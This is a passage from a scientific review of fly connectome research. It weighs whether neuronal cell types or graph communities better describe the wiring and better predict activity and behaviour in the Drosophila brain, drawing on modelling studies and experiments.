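If the types are known, there are 16 possible connections from A to B, of which four exist. Listing them takes 16 × *H*(1/4), or 13.0 bits, and the connections from B to C take the same. No other pair of types has connections, so the total is 26.0 bits. If the columns are known instead, each column has two connections in six possible places, which takes 5.5 bits, so the four columns take 22.0. Type and column together determine the whole circuit, so if both are known, listing the connections takes no bits.

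These figures leave out the bits needed to specify the partition. There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 neurons into three groups of four, so specifying one takes 12.5 bits. Specifying the columns takes 13.9 bits because there are 15,400 ways to divide the neurons into four groups of three.

| Partition known | Bits to list the connections | Bits to state the partition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 0 | 43.5 |
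| Types | 26.0 | 12.5 | 38.5 |
| Columns | 22.0 | 13.9 | 35.9 |
| Both | 0 | 21.7 | 21.7 |

The totals still exclude the connection rates, which would add a little to the description length. Even so, either partition alone shortens the description only slightly, while the two together cut it in half. The columns scored far higher than the types on modularity, but they are close in description length.

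The columns' small lead also depends on the wiring. If every A neuron connected to all four B neurons, and every B neuron to all four C neurons, the types would determine every connection, leaving 0 bits. The columns would reduce the number of bits only from about 105.5 to 104.6, since most connections would run between columns. Types describe the wiring better when neurons connect to every member of a partner type, and columns describe it better when each neuron connects only to its local partner.

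### What real data show about type and location

Jonas and Kording (2018), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, built a model that combines the two kinds of information. The probability of a connection depends on the types of the two cells and on the distance between them:

$$P(i \to j) = f_{g_i g_j}(d_{ij})$$

Each pair of types has its own function *f*, so one pair may connect only at close range and another over longer distances. The full model also includes the depth of each cell's body and synapses. The program infers the types and their number from the data.

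They tested it on 950 cells from a mouse retina, where, as in the fly's optic lobe, each type is spread across the visual field. A block model that used only connections returned small local groups, much like the toy circuit's columns. When they added distance, the groups spread across the whole retina and matched the anatomists' types much better. The match was best when they also included the depths. The program still found fewer types than the 71 anatomists had listed.

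Yet all the methods predicted fairly well which cells connect. Given a connected pair and an unconnected pair, they ranked the connected pair higher about 90% of the time. Predicting the wiring well therefore doesn't show that a method's groups are cell types, because small local groups can do it too.

Jonas and Kording did not apply the model to a fly, and the fly analyses have mostly examined type or location separately. For example, when Kopel shuffled the male fly's connections within pairs of types, the shuffled networks kept both the isolated set of central complex neurons and the uneven way a random walker spreads over the brain and nerve cord. The walker spends 42% of its time on the 1% of neurons it visits most in the real network, and 41% after this shuffling. The figure fell to 19% when Kopel preserved only the connection counts between broad classes of neuron, and to 9% when Kopel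 shuffled the targets freely.

Types therefore capture large-scale features of the wiring that broader classes miss. But we can infer little about local circuits from these features. In the toy circuit, the same shuffle would keep all four connections from A to B but would usually send some of them to the wrong column. The test is also easy to pass for types with one neuron on each side of the brain, since the shuffle can only swap the left and right neurons.

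*Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (Salova and Kovács, 2024) examined how neurons' locations relate to their connections in the hemibrain, without using cell types. The chance that two neurons connect falls roughly exponentially with the distance between their centres. A model based only on distance gave the best-connected neurons too few partners, and one based only on each neuron's number of partners placed connected neurons too far apart. A model combining the number of partners with the total wiring length predicted individual connections best. It also generally came closer to the real counts of small patterns, such as three neurons that all connect to each other.

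In FlyWire, location alone predicts connections fairly well. Sulyok, Balogh and Palla (2026), in *Network geometry of the Drosophila brain*, found that a connected pair of neurons is closer together than an unconnected pair about 86% of the time. When they replaced the neurons' real positions with positions on a two-dimensional map computed from the connections, the figure rose to 96%. The comparison favours the map because they built it from the same connections it was meant to predict. Still, the gap suggests that physical distance misses part of the structure, and cell type could plausibly explain some of what it misses.

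None of these fly analyses combines type and location in one model, so the toy circuit's last row has no equivalent for a real fly brain. How much a community label adds to cell type probably differs between regions. In the central brain, many types have one neuron per hemisphere, so knowing the two types and the side nearly identifies the two neurons, and a community label can add little. In the optic lobe, two types with 800 neurons each have 640,000 possible connections between them, and the types alone don't show which ones exist.

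## What have cell types allowed researchers to predict about activity and behaviour?

Cell types have helped researchers predict which neurons in a fly respond to light or dark, which detect motion and which trigger feeding. But most of these predictions also needed the wiring of individual neurons, and one successful model of the whole brain gives every neuron the same properties, whatever its type. No study appears to have tested whether graph communities would have worked as well as cell types.

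### A model of motion vision with 734 parameters

A connectome doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) estimated these values by training a model of the fly's motion pathways on a task. They took the wiring of 64 cell types from older maps of small parts of the optic lobe, assumed that it repeats exactly across the eye, and copied it over 721 columns. The network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

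The voltage *V_i* of neuron *i*, which belongs to type *t_i*, follows the equation

$$\tau_{t_i}\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}}_{t_i} + e_i + \sum_j \alpha_{t_i t_j}\,\sigma_{t_i t_j}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j)$$

The time constant *τ* sets how quickly the neuron responds, and *V*^rest is its voltage when it has no input. The term *e_i* is the light signal, which only photoreceptors receive. *N_ij* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* onto neuron *i*, *σ* is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and *α* is the strength of a single synapse. The function *f* is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it.

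The synapse counts and signs came from data, and training determined the other parameters. Neurons of the same type share a time constant *τ* and a resting voltage *V*^rest, and all connections from one type to another share a synapse strength *α*. Ten synapses are therefore twice as strong as five between the same two types, but five synapses between another pair of types may be stronger or weaker. This gives 734 trained parameters: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths. The neuron CT1 counts as two types because its parts act separately.

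Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point in clips from an animated film. A small second network converted the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received the activity at only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies. The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

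The first comparison was of contrast preference, meaning whether a neuron responds more strongly when light increases (ON) or decreases (OFF). Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the modelled cell types. The median prediction of the 50 models was correct for all 32, and the model that performed best on the task was correct for 30.

The models also reproduced the well-known finding that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark edges. They correctly predicted that the main neurons providing input to T4 and T5 have no preferred direction of motion. They also predicted that TmY3 neurons, which receive no input from known motion detectors, do have a preferred direction, which nobody had yet tested.

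Models with the right wiring but random parameters also predicted contrast preferences well, so the 32 correct predictions are less impressive than they seem. Direction is a harder test, and the random models did poorly on it.

Even after training, the 50 models differed in the direction preference they predicted for T4c, a subtype that detects upward motion. Some preferred upward motion, some preferred downward motion, and a third group had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average task error, at 5.297, but the downward group's was less than half a percent higher, at 5.316. The upward and downward groups also predicted opposite contrast preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4. Keeping only the models with the correct direction preference for T4c also gave the correct contrast preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. A recording from one cell type can therefore help determine properties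 of other types that the wiring and the task don't determine on their own.

### What did sharing by type contribute?

Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many parameters the model would need under successively stronger assumptions.

| Assumption added | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Neurons of a type share parameters and have the same pattern of inputs in every column | 3,046,355 |
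| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 observed connections between types exist | 55,185 |
| Synapse counts fix the relative strengths | 734 |

Sharing parameters within each cell type and repeating the wiring across the eye cut the number of parameters by a factor of 721, the number of columns. The remaining assumptions, which mostly come from the connectome, cut it by a further factor of about 4,000. Types still reduce the number of parameters when the connectome is known. If each of the 45,669 neurons had its own time constant and resting voltage, the model would need 91,338 of these values instead of 130.

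Two controls tested how fine the types need to be. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type and the four T5 subtypes into another, which left 58 types, did not make the predictions worse. The subtypes prefer different directions of motion, so these differences must come from the arrangement of their inputs, which the model took from the connectome. Merging all 64 types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions as poor as those of the random models. The model therefore needs more than three groups for sharing parameters, but no more than 58.

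These controls show that some grouping finer than excitation and inhibition matters, but not that it has to be by cell type, because none of them shared parameters within columns, communities or random groups of similar size. None gave each neuron its own parameters either.

Cell types were also not enough without more detailed wiring data. When the team specified only which types connect, and left training to work out which neurons connect and how strongly, the model predicted activity poorly. Adding the sign of each connection was enough to restore the contrast predictions. Predicting which neurons detect motion required the connections between individual cells, and predicting their preferred directions required synapse counts too.

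A simulation in the same paper suggests that a model can sometimes predict neural activity without using cell types. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover their neurons' activity from the wiring and the task alone, fitting a separate value for every neuron and connection. The median correlation between true and predicted responses was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every density. Fly wiring is very sparse and synapse counts give a rough measure of strength, so sharing values among neurons of the same type may be more of a convenience than a necessity. But the fitted networks had learned exactly the same task as the originals, whereas a fly's visual system does much more than estimate motion.

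Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*, built a model that does not fit parameters by type. For each neuron in FlyWire, they added up the paths leading to it from the cells just behind the photoreceptors and used the total to predict its response. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with 22 recorded responses to light turning on or off, against 0.33 for the earlier model of Lappalainen and colleagues. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Xie and colleagues chose a filter and an output function to bring their model's activity into line with recordings, while the earlier model used no recordings. Still, the result is strong for a model that uses types mainly to organise the display.

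Sharing by type can also hide differences within a type. *Imprecision in Vision*, a 2026 review, reports that Tm9 neurons, one of the main inputs to T5, vary in function even within one fly. All receive input from L3 and CT1, but only some receive input from a given nearby C3 or Dm12 neuron, with no apparent spatial pattern. The review suggests this uneven wiring could explain the differences in function. A model that repeats the same wiring in every column can't reproduce these differences.

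### Predicting orientation from wiring

The motion model reproduced mostly known results. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to predict what neurons do before anyone had recorded from them. At the time, experimenters had recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of the cell types in the optic lobe. Seung chose three Dm3 types and three TmY types, which connect to one another, and predicted that each responds best to edges or bars at a particular angle.

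The method relies on Tm1, a type with one neuron for each point in the fly's visual field. For each Dm3 neuron, Seung mapped which Tm1 neurons synapse onto it and how many synapses each one makes. This gives a map of the Dm3 neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to. The maps are typically about four times as long as they are wide, and those of the three Dm3 types point along the three axes of the eye's hexagonal grid, one axis per type. If a Dm3 neuron simply adds up its inputs, a bar aligned with the length of its map should excite it most.

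Seung could not have made this prediction from cell types alone. Tm1 is the strongest input to all three Dm3 types, so a table of connections between types does not show that they prefer different angles. The predicted angle depends on which Tm1 neurons connect to each cell. Seung then used the types to average the maps of hundreds of cells, and found that each type has a characteristic angle, even though individual cells vary.

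Each Dm3 type mostly inhibits the TmY type with the perpendicular orientation, which might sharpen the circuit's responses. TmY neurons mostly excite others of their own type, and this could help the fly fill in gaps in a broken outline. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes the same perpendicular arrangement in another reconstruction of the optic lobe, so it isn't specific to FlyWire.

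Seung also used the TmY types to explain existing recordings. LC15, a type that carries signals from the optic lobe to the central brain, receives input from all three TmY types, so it should respond to bars at any angle. Earlier recordings had shown that it does. This supports the reasoning, but less strongly than a successful prediction made in advance would. The wiring does not establish whether another type, LC10e, responds to either of two angles or only to both together, which would make it a corner detector.

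*Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) provides the best physiological evidence on such predictions. It compares the visual responses of 91 cell types with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation but surprisingly poor for receptive-field size. Strong inputs had a disproportionately large effect on a neuron's response. These results support Seung's method for predicting preferred angles but cast doubt on the receptive-field lengths and widths in his maps. Seung had warned that indirect excitatory paths could make the real receptive fields longer than predicted.

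In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) traced the pathway from the eye to the ring neurons of the ellipsoid body and used its wiring to predict which parts of the visual field drive the neurons. Recordings from ER4d and ER2 neurons agreed with the predictions.

Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, tested Seung's six types in a simulation. They fed bars at different angles into a model of 138,639 FlyWire neurons and measured how often each neuron fired. All six types were selective for orientation. Across the neurons they analysed, the preferred angle differed by an average of 13.7° from the angle predicted from direct inputs. This agreement shows that the rest of the network changes the preferred angle little in the model, but it doesn't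 independently confirm the predictions, because they and the simulation both use FlyWire's wiring.

The simulation also clearly failed for most T4 and T5 neurons, which hardly fired, although experiments have established their selectivity. Liew and colleagues suggest that the still images were too weak a stimulus for neurons that detect motion.

Their main claim is that neighbouring neurons in the simulation tend to prefer similar angles, forming a map across the optic lobe somewhat like those in the visual cortex of cats. The 2025 conference version left Dm3 and Dm15 neurons out of the main map. An erratum posted in September 2026 explains that these neurons form a thin layer in which the preferred angle depends largely on type, and shows that the wider map remains visible when they are included. Dm3 neurons make up 1,245 of the 1,710 orientation-selective neurons the team found in that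 part of the optic lobe. So type alone predicts the preferred angle fairly well for nearly three quarters of those neurons, while location seems to matter more for many of the others.

### A whole-brain model that treats all neurons alike

A model that gives every neuron the same properties can test whether type-specific properties are essential for predicting activity. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates 127,400 FlyWire neurons in this way. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The wiring sets the strength of each connection, and the predicted transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse. The team adjusted it so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons produced a reasonable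 response in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis when the fly feeds.

Researchers use cell types to choose which neurons to stimulate and which to measure. Shiu and colleagues, for example, clustered taste neurons by their connections and checked the clusters against the known responses of the neurons' synaptic partners to decide which neurons sense sugar and which sense water.

In the largest test, the team compared simulated activation of 106 cell types with real activation in flies. Each fly had a light-sensitive channel in just one of these cell types. The team shone red light on the flies and watched for movement of the part of the proboscis that MN9 controls.

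| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 types, or 87%, because most types do not move the proboscis. The model's value is clearer from the 14 types that do. It found 10 of them and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding this screen, the figure was 84%.

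Some of the other predictions were less obvious. Earlier work had linked taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to salt, but in the model they inhibited feeding. Activating them in flies reduced feeding responses to weak sugar and, as the model predicted, did not stop the response to strong sugar. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons synapse onto a neuron called aBN1. The model predicted that only one group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, the other group also excites neurons that inhibit aBN1, so counting only direct synapses would have given the wrong prediction.

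The failures have plausible explanations. Model neurons are silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. This may be why the model missed Phantom, an apparently inhibitory type that triggers feeding in flies, possibly by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also missed Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Assuming that the transmitter glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them raised the false-alarm rate in the screen from 1% to 16%.

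The study shows that a model can predict behaviour fairly accurately without giving each type its own physiology, but the arrangement of types may still matter. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths across the whole network as a control, sugar neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation before the shuffle. That shuffle destroys the pattern of connections between types as well as the pattern between individual neurons. Shuffling connections only within pairs of types, as Kopel did with the male brain, would show how much of the model's success depends on types.

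### How a type becomes an experiment

Researchers could test these predictions because they can often target a cell type with a driver line. In the standard method, a fly carries a gene for a protein called GAL4, which only certain neurons produce. GAL4 switches on a second gene that the experimenter has added, such as one for a channel that activates the neuron in red light, a channel that silences it in green light, or a protein that glows when the neuron is active. A single GAL4 line often labels several types. Split-GAL4 lines are more selective because they divide GAL4 into two halves, each controlled by a different genetic sequence, and the protein works only in neurons that produce both halves.

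Researchers can use the connectome to identify a cell type that may have a particular function, then use driver lines to test it. *Neural pathways and computations that achieve stable contrast processing* reports a search for the neuron that adjusts Tm9's sensitivity to match the overall light level. Physiological evidence pointed to an inhibitory neuron that collects signals from a wide area and releases glutamate. In FlyWire, Dm12 had these properties and was one of Tm9's main inputs. When the researchers activated Dm12 with light, Tm9's activity fell. *Connectomes* describes a similar case in the nerve cord, where wiring suggested that eight neurons called AN08B098 influence the fly's escape circuit. Activating them made the main escape neuron easier to excite.

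Communities are much harder to test this way. The 63-neuron community in the fan-shaped body contains six complete types, so an experimenter could in principle target it by combining up to six driver lines. A small community containing two of the 18 PFGs neurons is harder to target, because a line that labels PFGs would probably label the other 16 as well. Researchers usually have no genetic way to target a community on its own if it contains only part of a type.

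### Do types look better because the tools suit them?

Cell types may seem to explain more than communities partly because fly researchers built their tools around types. Most published recordings come from types with good driver lines. Even Xie and colleagues, who model neurons individually, had to judge their predictions against measurements organised by type. Nobody has a comparable library of recordings from communities.

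Cell typing also relies on earlier experiments. Schlegel and colleagues say that researchers can realise FlyWire's full potential only by matching its types to those already described in the literature. This is sensible, but it gives types an advantage over communities, because matching links a type to decades of findings that a newly discovered community lacks.

The accuracy figures also depend on which cell types were tested. Shiu and colleagues used a collection of driver lines that covers 138 types in the fly's main feeding centre, and tested the 106 that two groups of researchers could both confidently identify in FlyWire. The types left out may have been less distinct or harder to predict.

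Part of the advantage still comes from fly biology. A driver line can isolate a type because the type's neurons use the same combination of genetic switches. Some experiments also start from a behaviour, without choosing a type in advance. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* describes a screen in which researchers silenced the neurons labelled by many GAL4 lines and looked for flies that turned less in response to motion. The screen led them to two types, C2 and C3. Even so, the lines determined which sets of neurons the researchers could silence, so a community spread across many types would have been difficult to find.

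Ease of access makes cell types more useful to experimenters, and usefulness to experimenters was the fourth test set out at the start. Ease of access should not also count as evidence that types predict activity better.

### The comparison that nobody has run

No study appears to have compared cell types and communities as units in the same model of the fly brain. The successes above therefore show that types can be useful, but not that they are more useful than communities. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* similarly reports that clustering the hemibrain recovered well-studied circuits, but that it remains unclear under what models of activity those circuits would carry out distinct computations.

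Researchers could start with Lappalainen and colleagues' model, keeping its wiring and training task but making neurons share parameters within communities instead of types. A third version should use random groups of the same sizes, to show whether either grouping matters or only the number of parameters. The version with types would probably perform best, because a community in the optic lobe would mix fast and slow neurons, and ON and OFF neurons, that need different parameters.

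That comparison would be unfair to communities, though, because their members are supposed to work together and need not have the same physiology. A fairer test could use Shiu and colleagues' model, which is based on neither cell types nor communities. Researchers could stimulate a few neurons in a community and measure how much of the resulting activity stays inside it, compared with other sets of neurons of the same size and location. In existing simulations at matched strengths, sugar activates 377 neurons and water activates 391, with 250 in common. If communities are functional units, those 250 neurons should be concentrated in a few communities much more than expected by chance. Researchers would then need recordings from living flies to confirm that the neurons are active together.

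## What do cell types leave out, and do larger groups supply it?

Cell types leave out where a neuron sits and which individual neurons it connects to, and there are still thousands of types. Larger groups give researchers fewer units to track, and some suggest functions for neurons nobody has studied. But they mostly don't recover the missing detail, and experimenters have tested few of the functions proposed for these groups.

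### Thousands of types, many with one neuron per side

The whole brain has 37 times as many cell types as the optic lobe, and even the optic lobe's 227 types have too many connections to draw clearly. Matsliah and colleagues call a diagram of all these connections "visually overwhelming", and draw only the strongest input and the strongest output of each type. This leaves at most about 450 arrows, but it hides some important connections. For example, T2 neurons respond both when light increases and when it decreases. Their strongest input, Tm2, belongs to a pathway that signals decreases, and their second strongest, L5, belongs to one that signals increases. Together these inputs explain why T2 responds to both, but the diagram leaves out the input from L5.

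Grouping neurons by type also shrinks the graph much less in the central brain than in the optic lobe. Of the matched types, 59% have one neuron per hemisphere, so merging by type only joins each neuron to its counterpart in the other hemisphere. The consensus types of Schlegel and colleagues average about four neurons per hemisphere, compared with about 170 for types in the optic lobe. A few very large types, such as those of the Kenyon cells, raise the central brain average.

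When a type has many members, its label leaves out the differences between them. Kenyon cells fall into five main types. They receive smell information from around 130 projection neurons, which belong to 58 types, and Schlegel and colleagues describe this input as largely random. A Kenyon cell that samples five of the 58 types could have any of about 4.6 million combinations, and knowing the cell's own type reveals very little about which one it has. Communities are unlikely to help, because if the sampling is random, no grouping can summarise it. A researcher who wants to know which smells reach a particular Kenyon cell would then have to look up that cell's own connections.

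Position in the visual field is easier to describe, but it requires a coordinate rather than another group. An L1 neuron can sit in any of about 800 columns, and its column helps determine which neurons it connects to. Matsliah and colleagues compare the optic lobe to a convolutional network, an artificial network that repeats the same computation at every position in an image. The cell type corresponds to the computation and the column to the position. The columns form a regular grid, so the borders of any local communities drawn among them would be largely arbitrary.

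### Subsystems in the optic lobe

To simplify the optic lobe further, Matsliah and colleagues applied their typing procedure to the types themselves. They combined the connection vectors of all the neurons in each type into one vector, then clustered the 227 vectors by Jaccard distance. Cutting the resulting tree at a distance of 0.9 gave 16 groups and left three types ungrouped. Two vectors at that distance share only a tenth of their weight, so the groups are loose, and a different cutoff would give a different number of groups.

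The team then inferred what each group does from its best-known members, mostly types with about one neuron per column whose visual responses experimenters had already recorded. Four groups make up a proposed motion subsystem, which includes the motion detectors T4 and T5. Because two other groups include T2 and T3, which respond to small objects, the team proposed that their 51 types form an object subsystem. Matsliah and colleagues suggest that six similar types, including TmY3, may detect objects too. Lappalainen and colleagues' motion model predicted that TmY3 prefers a particular direction of motion. TmY3 could do both, and recordings from it could test each prediction.

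The proposed colour subsystem has surprisingly many types, 91. Matsliah and colleagues suggest that the fly might need so many to recognise colours under changing light, if it can do that at all, or that some of the types have other functions and belong in separate groups. The "colour" label is therefore much less certain for most of these types than for the few, such as Tm5a and Tm20, that earlier work had linked to colour vision.

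Each of the 16 groups brings together types with similar partners, whether or not those types connect to each other, so the groups are not communities. But the team used connection strength to combine groups into subsystems. They put two groups in the object subsystem because strong connections run between them in both directions, and they added a group of interneurons to the colour subsystem for a similar reason. A layout program that places strongly connected types close together also tended to place types from the same group near each other. At this scale, then, types with similar partners often connect to each other.

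Giving each type only one group obscures Mi4's links to several subsystems. Researchers traditionally placed Mi4 in a motion pathway because it synapses onto T4, but T4 neurons are among its weaker targets. Its strongest output goes to Mi9, which Matsliah and colleagues assign to a pathway for overall brightness, and Mi4 has other strong partners in the object and colour subsystems. The clustering puts Mi4 in the colour subsystem, along with Mi10, whose connections resemble Mi4's. But Mi10 also forms a loop with L3, Mi9 and Lawf1 that would fit better in the brightness pathway.

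A single label works much better for Tm9, because it sends 80% of its output synapses to two types involved in detecting motion. Matsliah and colleagues acknowledge that assigning every type to one subsystem is simplistic. They also provide the distances between all pairs of types, which avoid this problem but don't reduce the 227 types to a smaller number of groups.

### The inputs to an egg-laying neuron

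Communities may be most useful where type labels carry little information. Many types in the superior neuropils, at the top of the brain, have names such as SMP386, which indicates only that most of the type's synapses are in a neuropil called the SMP. In *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration*, Weber-Langstaff, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied many of these neurons through one cell they contact, the oviposition inhibitory neuron (oviIN).

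The fly has one oviIN on each side of the brain. These neurons inhibit the neurons that command egg-laying, and mating lifts this inhibition. A female also judges the firmness and taste of a surface before laying an egg, and researchers don't yet know how that information reaches the circuit. The right oviIN receives input from 536 cell types, more than any other neuron in the hemibrain. Only about 3% of its input synapses come from other neurons in the egg-laying circuit.

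Weber-Langstaff and colleagues took the 1,832 neurons that synapse onto the right oviIN, kept only the connections among them, and searched for communities with RenEEL at its coarsest setting. They found seven communities, each with 199 to 347 neurons and more than 100 cell types. Eighteen types have oviIN as their main target and send it at least 100 synapses, and every community contains at least one of these types. The team concludes that several pathways probably reach oviIN in parallel.

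Some neurons with related functions fell into the same community. For example, pC1d and aIPg neurons, which both promote aggression in females, share a community. An unstudied type in that community might therefore have a related function, which its name would not suggest. This is weak evidence, because each community contains many types and researchers have studied few of them.

The partition was repeatable. Across 30 runs with different random seeds, the mean Jaccard similarity was 0.89. The Jaccard similarity of two partitions is the number of neuron pairs that share a community in both, divided by the number that share one in at least one of them. Unlike the pair counts for the whole hemibrain, it ignores pairs that are in different communities in both partitions.

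Another check used connections that played no part in the search for communities. Neurons in the same community tend to share more of their inputs from elsewhere in the brain than neurons in different communities do. The communities therefore also group neurons by similar partners to some extent, as cell types do. The similarity was greater than when the team shuffled the community labels, but location alone might explain the difference, as in Kunin and colleagues' comparison with shuffled type labels.

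The seven communities aligned poorly with those of the whole hemibrain, with a Jaccard similarity below 0.2 at every resolution, only slightly higher than for shuffled labels. But the conflict is smaller than this suggests. Even if seven equal communities fitted perfectly inside one large community, the similarity would be only 0.14, because most pairs of neurons in the large community would be in different small ones.

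Even so, the boundaries clearly cross, since each of the seven communities in the smaller graph combines neurons from several hemibrain communities. FS1A neurons, which carry signals out of the fan-shaped body and are oviIN's strongest input, share a community with SMP386 neurons in the smaller graph but not in the whole hemibrain. In the whole hemibrain, each of these types has denser connections within its own neuropil. The smaller graph leaves out most of those neighbours, so the connections between FS1A and SMP386 make up a larger share of the remaining connections.

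The detected communities therefore depend on which neurons the analyst includes, as well as on the resolution. Restricting the graph makes sense for studying one neuron's inputs, but the resulting communities are groups of those inputs and may not be units of the whole brain.

Weber-Langstaff and colleagues say that they have not identified complete or even partial circuits, but their analysis suggests an experiment. FS1A neurons contact oviIN directly and also reach it through SMP386, SMP153 and SMP007, which connect to each other. Silencing these three types would show whether the indirect route changes how oviIN responds to signals from the fan-shaped body.

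### Communities of descending neurons

About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the fly's brain to its nerve cord. Activating just two of them can make a fly walk, yet many are active when a fly walks naturally. To explain this, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) propose in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* that some descending neurons recruit others.

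They activated three types with light while recording from the axons of other descending neurons in the neck. In each case, more of these axons became active than in control flies. They then repeated the activation in decapitated flies, where the light-activated axons could still signal to the nerve cord but could no longer recruit other descending neurons in the brain.

| Type activated | Behaviour in intact flies | Other descending neurons it contacts | Effect in headless flies |
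|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 | Walking forwards | 32 | No walking, but the abdomen contracts |
| aDN2 | Grooming the antennae | 23 | No grooming, but the front legs move towards the neck |
| MDN | Walking backwards | 14 | Still walks backwards |

The team then used the connectome to predict how decapitation would affect nine more types. As predicted, types that contact many other descending neurons no longer produced their normal behaviour, while types that contact few or none still did. For example, DNb02, which contacts 20 others, no longer made flies turn, but DNg14, which contacts none, still made them dip the abdomen. Decapitation removes the rest of the brain too, so these experiments can't show that descending neurons are the only ones a type needs to recruit.

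Braun and colleagues also searched for communities among the descending neurons, using the Louvain program. They counted excitatory synapses as positive and inhibitory ones as negative. Combining 100 runs gave 12 communities of at least ten neurons. The modularity was 0.27, compared with 0.12 for a network with shuffled connections. The shuffled network was an easy baseline to beat because the shuffling did not preserve how many partners each neuron has.

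Neurons in the same community mostly excite each other, while connections between communities are mostly inhibitory. This would make sense if the communities control behaviours that a fly can't perform at the same time. But the method partly guarantees the pattern, because it gives inhibitory connections negative weights and tends to put neurons joined by negative weights in different communities.

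The team assigned behaviours to the communities using earlier findings and predictions about 132 of the neurons. Grooming neurons are mostly in one community, which sends much of its output to the part of the nerve cord that controls the front legs. Neurons for walking and steering are in two communities, one mainly for the right side of the brain and the other for the left. This split separates neurons of the same type, including DNp09 and MDN. It may be useful for studying turns, but walking straight requires the two sides to work together.

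The experiments did not test the communities, because the recordings did not identify which descending neurons became active. It is therefore unclear whether those neurons belonged to the same community as the activated type. If researchers could identify the recorded axons, the same experiment would show whether activity that starts in a community mostly stays there.

### Behavioural groups across the brain and nerve cord

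*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* groups descending neurons together with about 1,800 ascending neurons, which run from the nerve cord to the brain. It calls some of the groups "behaviour-centric modules", but it forms them by comparing neurons' direct inputs and outputs, so they are more like the optic lobe subsystems than communities.

Groups formed this way can include neurons that oppose each other. DNp10, which drives landing, shares a group with AN06B002, which receives signals from leg sensors and appears to inhibit DNp10. This inhibition might stop the leg from extending further once it touches a surface. A search like that of Braun and colleagues would treat the inhibition as a reason to separate the two neurons, even though they seem to work together.

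To work out what each group might do, the team estimated which sensory neurons influence it, and how strongly it influences the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs. The estimates come from a linear model:

1. Inject a steady signal into the source neurons.
2. Set the activity of every other neuron to the weighted sum of its inputs, where the weight of a connection is its share of the receiving neuron's input synapses.
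3. Measure the activity of the target neurons once it stops changing, and put it on a logarithmic scale.

One group receives its strongest influence from taste sensors inside the mouthparts and strongly influences the throat and salivary glands, so the team links it to feeding. Another receives strong input from touch sensors and external taste sensors, and the team links it to probing food before a meal. The influence scores do not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the team calls them "no substitute for experiments".

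Only 9.3% of the ascending and descending neurons had known functions. Neurons with similar known functions generally had similar connections, which supports the method, but the proposed roles of most other neurons are still predictions. Some neurons also seem to have more than one role. DNg27, for example, connects to both motor neurons that power flight and neurons that release an energy-mobilising hormone.

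The same study provides stronger evidence for a simpler grouping, by body part. Across 14 body parts, the neurons that control muscles and organs generally receive more influence from sensors in the same part than from sensors elsewhere. A clustering algorithm could not have created this pattern, because the groups come from anatomy and the team checked them against the wiring afterwards. The result is still based on estimated influence rather than measured activity.

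### Grouping neurons by their origin

Researchers can also define groups of neurons by their developmental origin instead of their connections or shapes. A stem cell in the developing central brain typically produces two sets of neurons, called hemilineages. Schlegel and colleagues identified 183 hemilineages in FlyWire, mainly by following the bundles in which the neurons' fibres enter the brain. These hemilineages contain 88% of the neurons in the central brain. Most of the remaining neurons probably formed earlier, in the embryo.

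Hemilineages are far fewer than cell types, and most contain between 60 and 282 neurons, counting both sides of the brain. Their sizes differ by 3% on average between the left and right sides, and the sizes of the 125 hemilineages also found in the hemibrain correlate almost perfectly with those in FlyWire. There is no comparable evidence that communities are consistent across flies.

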